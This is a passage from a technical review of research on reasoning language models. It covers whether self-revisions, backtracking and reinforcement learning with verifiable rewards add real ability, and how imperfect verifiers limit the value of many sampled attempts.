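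Removing the revisions gave a similar result. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and it used 30% fewer tokens. When they added a second small model to predict which problems would benefit from a longer trace, the accuracy loss was 2.9 points and the reduction in tokens was 24.5%.

These results count against the idea that reasoning models succeed mainly by replacing wrong answers with right ones. They don't show how much the models check before the first candidate answer, where they generate most of their tokens. *ARBOR* (2026) notes that removing seemingly redundant text that precedes the answer lowers accuracy, so such text may still be useful.

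### What training on revisions changes

If revisions rarely change the answer, it is unclear why models learn so much from traces full of them. To investigate, Kang and colleagues cut traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at one of the first six candidate answers, then trained two one-shot models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the cut traces. Every training set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the longest traces covered about half as many problems as the set with the shortest.

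The longer traces still worked better. With traces from Qwen3-8B, cutting at the sixth candidate instead of the first raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later revisions for only 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, revisions accounted for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained. Kang and colleagues suggest that traces with more revisions expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem.

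They also varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no consistent trend. For every mixture, the candidate after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, so imitating corrections did not teach these models to correct their own mistakes.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the accuracy of first candidates by 7.7 points and the contribution of revisions by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Either sharpening or better checking before the first candidate would produce this pattern. Both models had already learned from R1's traces, so the comparison covers only part of the step from a one-shot model to a reasoning model.

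### Checks after a complete answer

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when they double-check a finished answer. They sorted 277,534 steps from mathematics traces into 17 categories, such as looking for an error, explaining why an attempt failed, and changing strategy. Most of the steps came from the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

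R1's late checks fixed only five wrong answers, and all five were formatting errors. Another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none of its wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning and rarely examined the cause of a problem.

The team then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut the trace after that answer, and prompted the model to explain the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of them, so the models could often find the right answer when prompted, though they had not done so on their own. However, the team already knew that all 62 answers were wrong. A model working alone would have to identify which answers to recheck, and the same prompt might lead it to replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

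Late checks do even less when the task has no single right answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people stop to think. Each question needed an obvious but wrong answer and one correct answer, and could not copy a published item. They then told each model which questions had failed, and had it write advice for itself and try again.

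The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But one new try at each failure would already bring the total to about 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23) if each replacement question had the same 23% chance of being valid. When a new attempt also failed, it repeated the original type of mistake 85% of the time. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

Newer models may check better. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the more recent MiniMax-M2 and found that checking for errors was more common in its correct traces than in its incorrect ones, which was not true of the older models. But this is only a correlation, and correlations between revision and accuracy are unusually hard to interpret.

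### Why revision can look harmful

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, studied spontaneous changes of direction, in which a model abandons one strategy for another partway through a trace. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o then looked for such changes in over a million traces and found them in 6.3%.

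For the smallest model, traces with a change of direction were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. This gap partly reflects the mix of tasks, since about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a change. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 points. In crosswords, traces with a change were correct about twice as often as the others, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant when attempts at the same clue were compared.

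The general problem is that hard problems cause both revisions and wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems:

| | Attempts with a revision | Attempts without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 10 of 10 correct | 81 of 90 correct |
| Hard problem | 27 of 90 correct | 2 of 10 correct |
| Both together | 37% correct | 83% correct |

Attempts with a revision do 10 points better on each problem, yet 46 points worse overall.

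Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this distortion but leaves another. A model may revise because an attempt has already gone wrong. Suppose it makes an error in half its attempts, revises only those, and corrects 30% of them. Its revised attempts are right 30% of the time and its other attempts are always right, even though revising never did any harm.

This also limits what we can conclude from *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025), which compared 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models. For most models, traces with a smaller share of text reviewing earlier steps were more often correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The best predictor of correctness was the share of steps in abandoned branches. In all ten models, traces with a smaller share of these steps were more often correct.

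Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the failed branches from traces with wrong answers and had the model continue, which raised accuracy by about 8% to 14%. A rejected attempt stays in the text that the model reads, so it can still mislead the model. This is a problem for the search view's premise that a failed check helps with the next attempt. But the edited traces had all ended in wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show how often a failed branch had helped.

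Forcing revisions also avoids the selection problem, because the experimenter chooses which attempts the model revises. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro gave their smallest model every problem again with the instruction "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as the second pass corrected 50,574 answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. Independent new attempts would have averaged about 32% again, so a second try alone doesn't explain the gain. In crosswords, corrections only slightly outnumbered new errors (5,380 against 5,004).

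Forcing a model to reconsider can therefore help even when the model's own changes of direction don't. This result fits both the search view and the longer-computation view, because the second pass gave the model more steps as well as a reason to check. The models were also weak by current standards, and training had raised the smallest one's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%.

### Early repairs and late clusters

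The timing of a revision may matter more than whether it happens. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking off, scored how strongly each line reconsidered earlier work. Successive reversals that started within 500 words of each other counted as one cluster. The table covers moderate to severe reversals on AIME 2024.

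| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one reversal | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first reversal | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
| Clusters of two or more per trace | about 1.2 | about 4 |
| Chance that a line near the end is a reversal | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |

Most correct traces contain a reversal, so stopping a model at the first one would be a mistake. Wrong traces differ mainly in that they continue to reverse, often several times in close succession and near the end. Wrong traces also had more clusters of reversals in all 11 other combinations of model and benchmark, though the difference was smaller on GPQA Diamond.

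Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reasonably describe early, isolated repairs as compatible with success. It would be an overstatement to say that models repair errors sooner in correct traces. The median wrong trace was about 14,900 words long and the median correct one about 5,750, so the first reversal comes earlier in a wrong trace as a share of its length. Late clusters may also be a symptom of being stuck, since a model can stop once it has found a convincing answer but otherwise keeps trying.

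### Why revision can look helpful

Bias can also make checking look more useful than it is. On easy problems, a model often reaches an answer early and has room to confirm it several times. The extra candidates that Qwen3-8B wrote on MATH-500 would have this effect even if the checks did nothing. Attempts that run out of tokens before a first answer add to the effect because they contain no late checks.

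This affects how to read the favourable result from Cui and Ye, who studied HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. The model reasons without text by repeatedly passing its activations through the same layers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so it can answer after any of them. Cui and Ye ran 30 repetitions on 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option after every repetition.

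In 32% of cases, the model favoured one option for at least three repetitions and later settled on another. Its answers were 34% more accurate in these cases than in the rest. In 72% of these reversals, it abandoned the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. When asked how to classify starfish, for example, it first favoured "fish" and then settled on "echinoderm".

The new option was correct in 52% of reversals. If the 34% is a relative difference, the model was right about 39% of the time without a reversal. But that comparison group also includes cases where the model never settled on anything, which makes reversals look better than they are. HUGINN's reversals also happened before it gave any answer, so they resemble checks during the work more than DeepSeek-R1's late double-checks.

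*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that revision helps, because it compares the initial and final answers within each trace. The study tested 11 recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures, characters and their positions stand for a word or phrase. These puzzles are a favorable test for the search view, because a solver often has to drop an obvious reading and can check a new one against the clues.

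Final answers were more accurate than initial ones for all 11 models, by between 0.6 and 11.4 percentage points. Qwen 3.8 Max improved from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong initial answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. That is a much better record than R1's late checks, though the newer models and the different task could both have contributed to the difference. The comparison also leaves out traces that don't show both answers, and some models' traces show very little of their reasoning.

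Even these models missed many chances to improve. Depending on the model, 8% to 60% of the better interpretations that appeared in a trace were absent from its later reasoning. In 33% to 67% of the traces that identified a conflict between the answer and the clues, no useful revision followed.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether the earlier text was hindering the models. They took 60 cases in which Qwen 3.7 Plus had identified a conflict while favouring a wrong answer, and had it continue with or without its previous reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduced how often it kept the wrong answer from 57% to 25%, but increased how often it reached the right answer only from 10% to 18%. Removing it also led to more errors in cases where the model had been right. As in the experiment with deleted branches, earlier text can lead a model to keep a mistake, though it may also contain something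 the model needs.

### Backtracking against parallel attempts

Even useful backtracking uses tokens that could have gone to new attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared backtracking with making new attempts at equal computation on Countdown and hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles. They trained small transformers from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

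For each game, one model learned from the complete record of a depth-first search, including its dead ends, and a second learned only from the correct path. At test time, the first model wrote one long trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the second made many independent attempts, and an exact check identified any correct solution.

One long trace takes more computation than several short attempts with the same total number of tokens, because each new token attends to itself and all earlier ones. A sequence of T tokens therefore involves T(T + 1)/2 comparisons. One trace of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million comparisons, about eight times the 1.05 million needed for eight attempts of 512 tokens. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so it is the same in both cases.

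Backtracking lost on Countdown and won on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues identify two reasons why it can do badly.

One explanation for the backtracking model's results on Countdown is that it copied a poor search. The depth-first search solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and the model made many mistakes on the same puzzles that the search got wrong. The model trained on correct paths could find better strategies, and it solved most of its puzzles in fewer than 10 attempts. Making the backtracking model larger made no difference on Countdown, because it was already close to the limit of the search it imitated. In Sudoku, the search solved about 98% of the puzzles, so the model still had a lot to learn from it.

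The other reason is that the traces spell out every step of the search, so a model trained on them gets too little practice at doing steps internally. When the team removed one intermediate step from the Countdown traces, the model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102, and backtracking did about as well as parallel attempts.

Whether backtracking beats parallel attempts also depends on the structure of the problem. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three operations, so starting again loses little work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells, and a new attempt discards every correct cell filled in so far. Qin and colleagues tested this by joining two Countdown puzzles, which narrowed or reversed the advantage of parallel attempts. Starting Sudoku puzzles with 10 more cells filled in reduced the advantage of backtracking for the 38-million-parameter model, though the results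 for a smaller model were unclear.

The comparison favors parallel attempts because both games have a perfect verifier that takes almost no compute to run. When the team used majority voting on Countdown instead, many attempts did little better than one. These tiny models also lacked knowledge and habits that a model can use in a long trace, so the result may not carry over to large reasoning models.

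The same reinforcement learning algorithm then changed the two Countdown models in different ways. The model trained on correct paths came to solve about 40% of the test puzzles on its first attempt, but before this training it could already solve all of those within 64 attempts, and further attempts now helped it much less. The backtracking model moved away from the search it had copied, learned to search better, and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles.

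## Can trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

A model that has failed a problem 1,024 times may still solve it on the next attempt, so it is hard to tell whether RLVR adds solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent (sharpening). The main evidence for sharpening, from Yue and colleagues, is that base models catch up with trained ones when both get hundreds of attempts. Critics object to that test, and several groups report training methods that keep the trained model ahead even with that many attempts.

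### What hundreds of attempts can show

Setting the chance of K failures in a row, (1 − p)^K, to 5% gives the highest success rate p that is still plausible after K failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

Whether a model "cannot" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets, because any reasonable model would eventually solve everything with unlimited attempts. After 256 failures, a model's success rate on a problem could still be 1.2%, and after 1,024 failures it could be 0.3%. A problem with a success rate of 0.5% stays unsolved through 256 attempts 28% of the time, so two runs of the same model would disagree about which problems it can solve.

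The comparison also depends on whether that budget is counted in attempts or tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. With 256 attempts each, both solved about 61.5%. But the trained model's responses were twice as long, averaging 6,504 tokens to the base model's 3,248. When limited to the same number of tokens as the base model, the trained model got only 128 attempts and solved 57.1%.

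### Counting only valid reasoning

Lucky guesses distort the comparison in the other direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models often reach the right answer through wrong or incomplete reasoning. The paper's alternative measure, CoT-pass@k, is calculated like pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct.

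If 8 of 1,024 attempts at a problem give the right answer, but only one of the 8 has valid reasoning, pass@256 is about 0.90 and CoT-pass@256 is 0.25.

The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR on mathematics. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each one several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. CoT-pass@k showed little difference on MATH-500, where the base model finds valid solutions within a few attempts, and no improvement on Minerva, which has many physics problems.

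The result depends on the small model used as a judge, which may approve a flawed solution or reject a valid one for skipping steps. At k = 1,024, a single wrong approval can make a problem count as solved. Wen and colleagues tried to limit these errors by scoring the verdicts in three ways, from accepting a solution if any check approved it to accepting it only if every check did, and by reading some of the hardest cases themselves. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found that their base model had valid reasoning for most of the hardest AIME problems it solved. The two teams tested different models and read solutions to only a few problems closely.

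Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO tends to make valid reasoning more common if valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. For example, suppose that 10% of attempts are valid and that valid attempts are right 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. In a large group, valid attempts then get an average score of +1.42 and invalid ones −0.16. But the proof assumes that the model already produces some valid reasoning, so it is consistent with the view that RLVR only sharpens. The effect is also slow. When the team repeated the training, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time within 180 steps, but many of those correct responses still contained flawed reasoning.

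ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, suggests a different reply: most experiments train too briefly on too few kinds of problems. Earlier runs, it suggests, often covered a single domain, such as mathematics, and ended before the model had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after training but also lower pass@k. Both can be true if the trained model solves some problems it couldn't solve before but fails on others it could. An average over a benchmark would hide this.

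### Learning to combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided benchmarks that the base model might have seen. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of text and gave them meaningless names, such as func_16. One function removes adjacent duplicate letters and another doubles every letter. Applying them in that order turns "aab" into "ab" and then "aabb". Applying them in the reverse order gives "ab".

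Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately. It then trained with reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, with the definitions hidden and rewards given only for the final answer. The tests combined functions that were not used in this second stage.

Reinforcement learning on problems that combined at most two functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three, and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four. Reinforcement learning on single functions alone left accuracy near zero on combinations of three or more. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems hardly helped either. The gain therefore depended on both combined problems and reinforcement learning.

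At large k, the results were the opposite of Yue and colleagues'. On combinations of five functions, the trained model led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could often solve given enough attempts, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as it usually does. Yuan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks on which the base model already does well provide little incentive to learn a new skill during training and make any new skill hard to detect.

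However, the starting model may have been unusually bad at combining functions. It had just learned from thousands of single-function problems, and on three-function problems more than half of its responses ignored the combination. Reinforcement learning eliminated this error, so part of its effect may have been to undo a habit from the first stage.

Training on strings also raised accuracy on three-number puzzles in the number game Countdown from about 17% to 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. This worked only in a model that had already learned the basic Countdown operations. A more general habit of working through every part of a problem could explain the gain just as well as a new skill could.

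Other attempts to teach models to combine skills have had mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined problems also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills barely helps with combined problems. Both findings are consistent with Yuan and colleagues' result for single functions.

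*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with it, because reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems had no effect unless earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise reports less than 3% accuracy when reinforcement learning began directly on chains of four string functions. After a supervised warm-up on combinations, accuracy was 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 50% and 61%.

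The most likely reason for the disagreement is that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model sometimes solved two-function problems before the second stage, but a model that starts training on longer chains may never solve one. Never solving a problem therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn to solve it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the model may already have all the parts of a solution and be able to learn to combine them.

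Training on combined problems also helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) linked pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 78.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 58.5% when trained on the original problems. However, these figures are average accuracy per attempt, which sharpening could also raise. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) suggests that learning to combine skills has limits. After reinforcement learning on separate programming skills, a model solved 60% to 70% of the problems that combined them, but almost none that required a new kind of solution.

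### Help with problems the model never solves

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models outside help with the problems that ordinary RLVR cannot use. They ran three rounds of the following steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem 256 times, and the team sorts the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
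2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but easy enough to produce some correct answers.

The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Their training method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these. But the total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

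This shows that a few teacher solutions followed by reinforcement learning can raise pass@256, but not that reinforcement learning caused the increase. The study had no control in which models only imitated the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises pass@k.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base on four years of the same competition. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt. A short output limit could explain such scores, in which case some of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

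### How ordinary training loses solutions

Zhou argues that ordinary RLVR loses rare correct solutions because its small groups of attempts seldom contain them. If so, the losses should be concentrated among "boundary" problems, which Zhou defined as those the base model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on these problems fell by 39 points after ordinary GRPO.

Zhou then tried to prevent the loss. Before training on a problem, the base model attempts it eight times. If it succeeds at least once, training proceeds normally. If all eight attempts fail, the model gets no reward for that problem, only a penalty for moving away from the base model's token probabilities. With this rule, about 70% of the training problems were protected. The table gives results on the Omni-MATH test problems for the base model and the main methods, with two single-run controls:

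| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, 1,000 updates | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, stopped after 300 updates | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| GRPO without the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| GRPO with protection | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The last 700 updates of ordinary GRPO did not raise pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by about 2 points. Leaving out the problems that the base model had failed eight times gave nearly half the benefit of protecting them. A general penalty for drifting from the base model is less reliable. It raised pass@256 slightly in Zhou's test, but Yue and colleagues found that a weaker version of it made pass@128 much worse.

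The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and some of it is inconsistent. The paper reports an average of 654 boundary problems lost under GRPO but only 201 lost among all problems, so the size of the effect on boundary problems is uncertain. Zhou claims only that protection preserves solutions the base model already had, not that it creates new ones.

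### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

These studies compare models before and after training. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues instead asked which of the trained model's choices produce its gain. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, excluding any that appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

The two models also write differently. The trained model nearly always begins "Alright, I have this problem", and it uses "Wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. To find out which differences matter, the team built a decoder, a program that chooses each token, which consults both models:

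1. Both models read the problem and the text written so far.
2. The decoder finds the token that each model considers most probable.
3. If the two tokens are the same, the base model picks the next token at random from its own probabilities, as usual.
4. If they differ, the decoder writes the trained model's most probable token.
5. Both models read the extended text, and the process repeats.

In one response, after "404 + 405 = 809", the decoder wrote the trained model's choice, "Wait", followed by a question about whether anything had been counted twice.

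The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet the result was nearly as good as using it for the whole response:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | Share of pass@1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% | negative |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
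| Trained model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

The single word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain, perhaps because it leads the base model to work more carefully. This figure is imprecise, since "Alright, I" recovered only 17% and the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs. The later replacements contributed more, adding 5.2 points after the same opening. Using the base model's top token in the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of the 5.2 points came from the trained model's particular choices.

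Writing "Wait" more often did not help. The fixed rule inserted the word where the base model began a new section right after a formula, even if there was nothing to check. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. All 282 responses with six or more such insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word nearly as often. So the trained model seems to have learned when to pause, as Venhoff and colleagues would predict. But pauses are only a small part of what the trained model contributes. In successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

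Power sampling, which sharpens the base model without training, did not match the trained model either. On AIME 2024 it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the trained model. On AIME 2025 it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most probable token. The method worked poorly on long responses. Under the same 8,192-token limit, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain in three pairs of models, while borrowing tokens recovered at least 86%.

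Responses with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4 per cent that were borrowed came to about 250 per response. These tokens also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards. They made its responses nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may come from longer computation.

The result is also hard to classify as sharpening or new ability. The base model can write nearly all of a good solution once something else makes the decisive choices. But on its own it might almost never make all of those choices correctly, even if it is fairly likely to get each one right.

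Borrowing tokens also preserved more solutions than training did. With 256 attempts, the decoder solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be due to chance, and the decoder has to run both models for every token. Choosing at random which model writes each whole response solved only 61.5%. The trained model has therefore learned token choices that help solve more problems than it solves alone. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that it has solutions the base model lacks.

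### Why small open models may mislead

The trained model in this study had 4 billion parameters and came from step 460 of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was more than 150 times as large and trained for over 20 times as many steps. Wen and colleagues note that most published RLVR studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because reinforcement learning is expensive.

Scale could change the answer in either direction. A larger base model is more likely to solve a hard problem occasionally, which gives training correct solutions to reinforce, and training on a wider range of tasks offers more skills to combine. But a larger base model may also start with more solutions that training can make it lose the ability to find, and longer training may increase that loss. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RLVR on a much larger scale could eventually beat the base model. Outside researchers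 can rarely test this, because developers of the strongest models seldom release the base versions and often combine RLVR with other kinds of training.

### An experiment that would decide the question

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested on a small scale whether a trained model can solve problems its base model cannot. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen and could check every step it wrote. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the final answer, and it learned to solve new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains levelled off and the model took many invalid shortcuts. The main question is whether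 reinforcement learning has the same effect in large language models.

To test this, researchers would need a large base model with known training data, and new problems in formal mathematics, where a proof checker can rule out lucky guesses. They would train one copy with RLVR for a long time on many kinds of problems, and another only on the base model's own correct proofs. If the first copy received any teacher solutions, they would train a third on the same solutions without reinforcement learning. All comparisons should use equal compute.

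For problems that the base model never solves, researchers could also calculate how likely it is to write the trained model's proofs, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token. If a proof has a probability of one in a billion, the base model would need a billion attempts on average to write it. The base model might be more likely to write a different proof, or the same proof in different words, so the calculation should cover many versions.

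The researchers should choose a threshold in advance, such as one success in ten million attempts, because no result would show that the base model's chance is exactly zero. If the base model's estimated chance on most of the newly solved problems is above the threshold, RLVR has mainly made existing solutions more frequent. If the chance is far below the threshold, and the copies trained without reinforcement learning fail too, RLVR has added an ability that the base model lacks in practice.

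## How an imperfect verifier limits test-time search

If a model writes a correct proof once in ten million attempts, someone still has to find that proof among the failures. A proof checker can do this, but most tasks have no comparable checker. The value of extra attempts therefore depends on how a system chooses among them.

An exact verifier, such as a proof checker, never accepts a wrong answer. A majority vote needs no verifier. An imperfect verifier, such as a short list of tests or another language model, makes mistakes when it accepts or scores attempts.

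### More correct answers, but hardly any better choices

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts per problem. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) On mathematics problems they tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems:

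| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is correct | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Chosen answer is correct (method that improved most) | 40.5% | 41.4% |

With a hundred times as many attempts, the model found a correct answer to nearly every problem, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose by less than a percentage point. Lucky guesses do not seem to be the main reason for this gap. The team read 105 solutions with correct answers to easier problems from GSM8K and found valid reasoning in 96 of them, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to select.

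Programmers can use tests to choose among a model's attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. However, the 56% relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new bug may not have tests that detect it.

### Where a majority vote ends up

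Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A vote that picks the most common answer among 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the vote is almost never right, although about 300 of the answers are correct. If no wrong answer came up more than 5% of the time, the vote among 100 attempts would almost always be right.

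Voting is in effect an extreme form of sharpening. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of samples grows, a vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of voting among the attempts levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Most of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones the model usually got wrong, but its errors were too scattered for any one wrong answer to win.

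Voting also works only when software can check whether two answers match. Two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same text, so simply counting identical answers does not work for them.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

A verifier can do better than a vote because it can pick out a rare correct answer. Suppose 10% of the attempts at a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. If the system returns the first accepted answer, it is right in 95 of 140 cases, or about 68% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but they don't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

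In general, let p be the share of attempts that are correct, t the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance that N independent attempts lead to a correct final answer:

success = (tp / s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N], where s = tp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that an attempt passes. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction tp/s is the share of passing answers that are correct, and it does not depend on N. The table shows the chance of success when t is 95%:

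| Attempts that are correct | Wrong answers accepted | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.95% | 7.3% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.95% | 9.1% | 59.0% | 90.6% |

The same verifier limits accuracy to 68% on the easier problem and 16% on the harder one, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by much more on the harder problem. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the limit on the harder problem would rise to about 91%, though reaching it would take hundreds of attempts.

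When an answer passes, the odds that it is correct rise by a factor of t/f, which is 19 for the first two rows. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 19 to 99, a 16% chance of being correct. Accepting every correct answer would raise the factor only to 20, while accepting just 0.1% of wrong answers would raise it to 950. With plenty of attempts, rejecting a correct answer does little harm, since further attempts will produce another.

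When a model has only one attempt at each problem, an imperfect verifier can greatly reduce the number it solves. Iyengar analysed a language model that judged software fixes on another version of SWE-bench. Submitting every first attempt fixed 32.5% of the bugs. Submitting only those the judge rated at least 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

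### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

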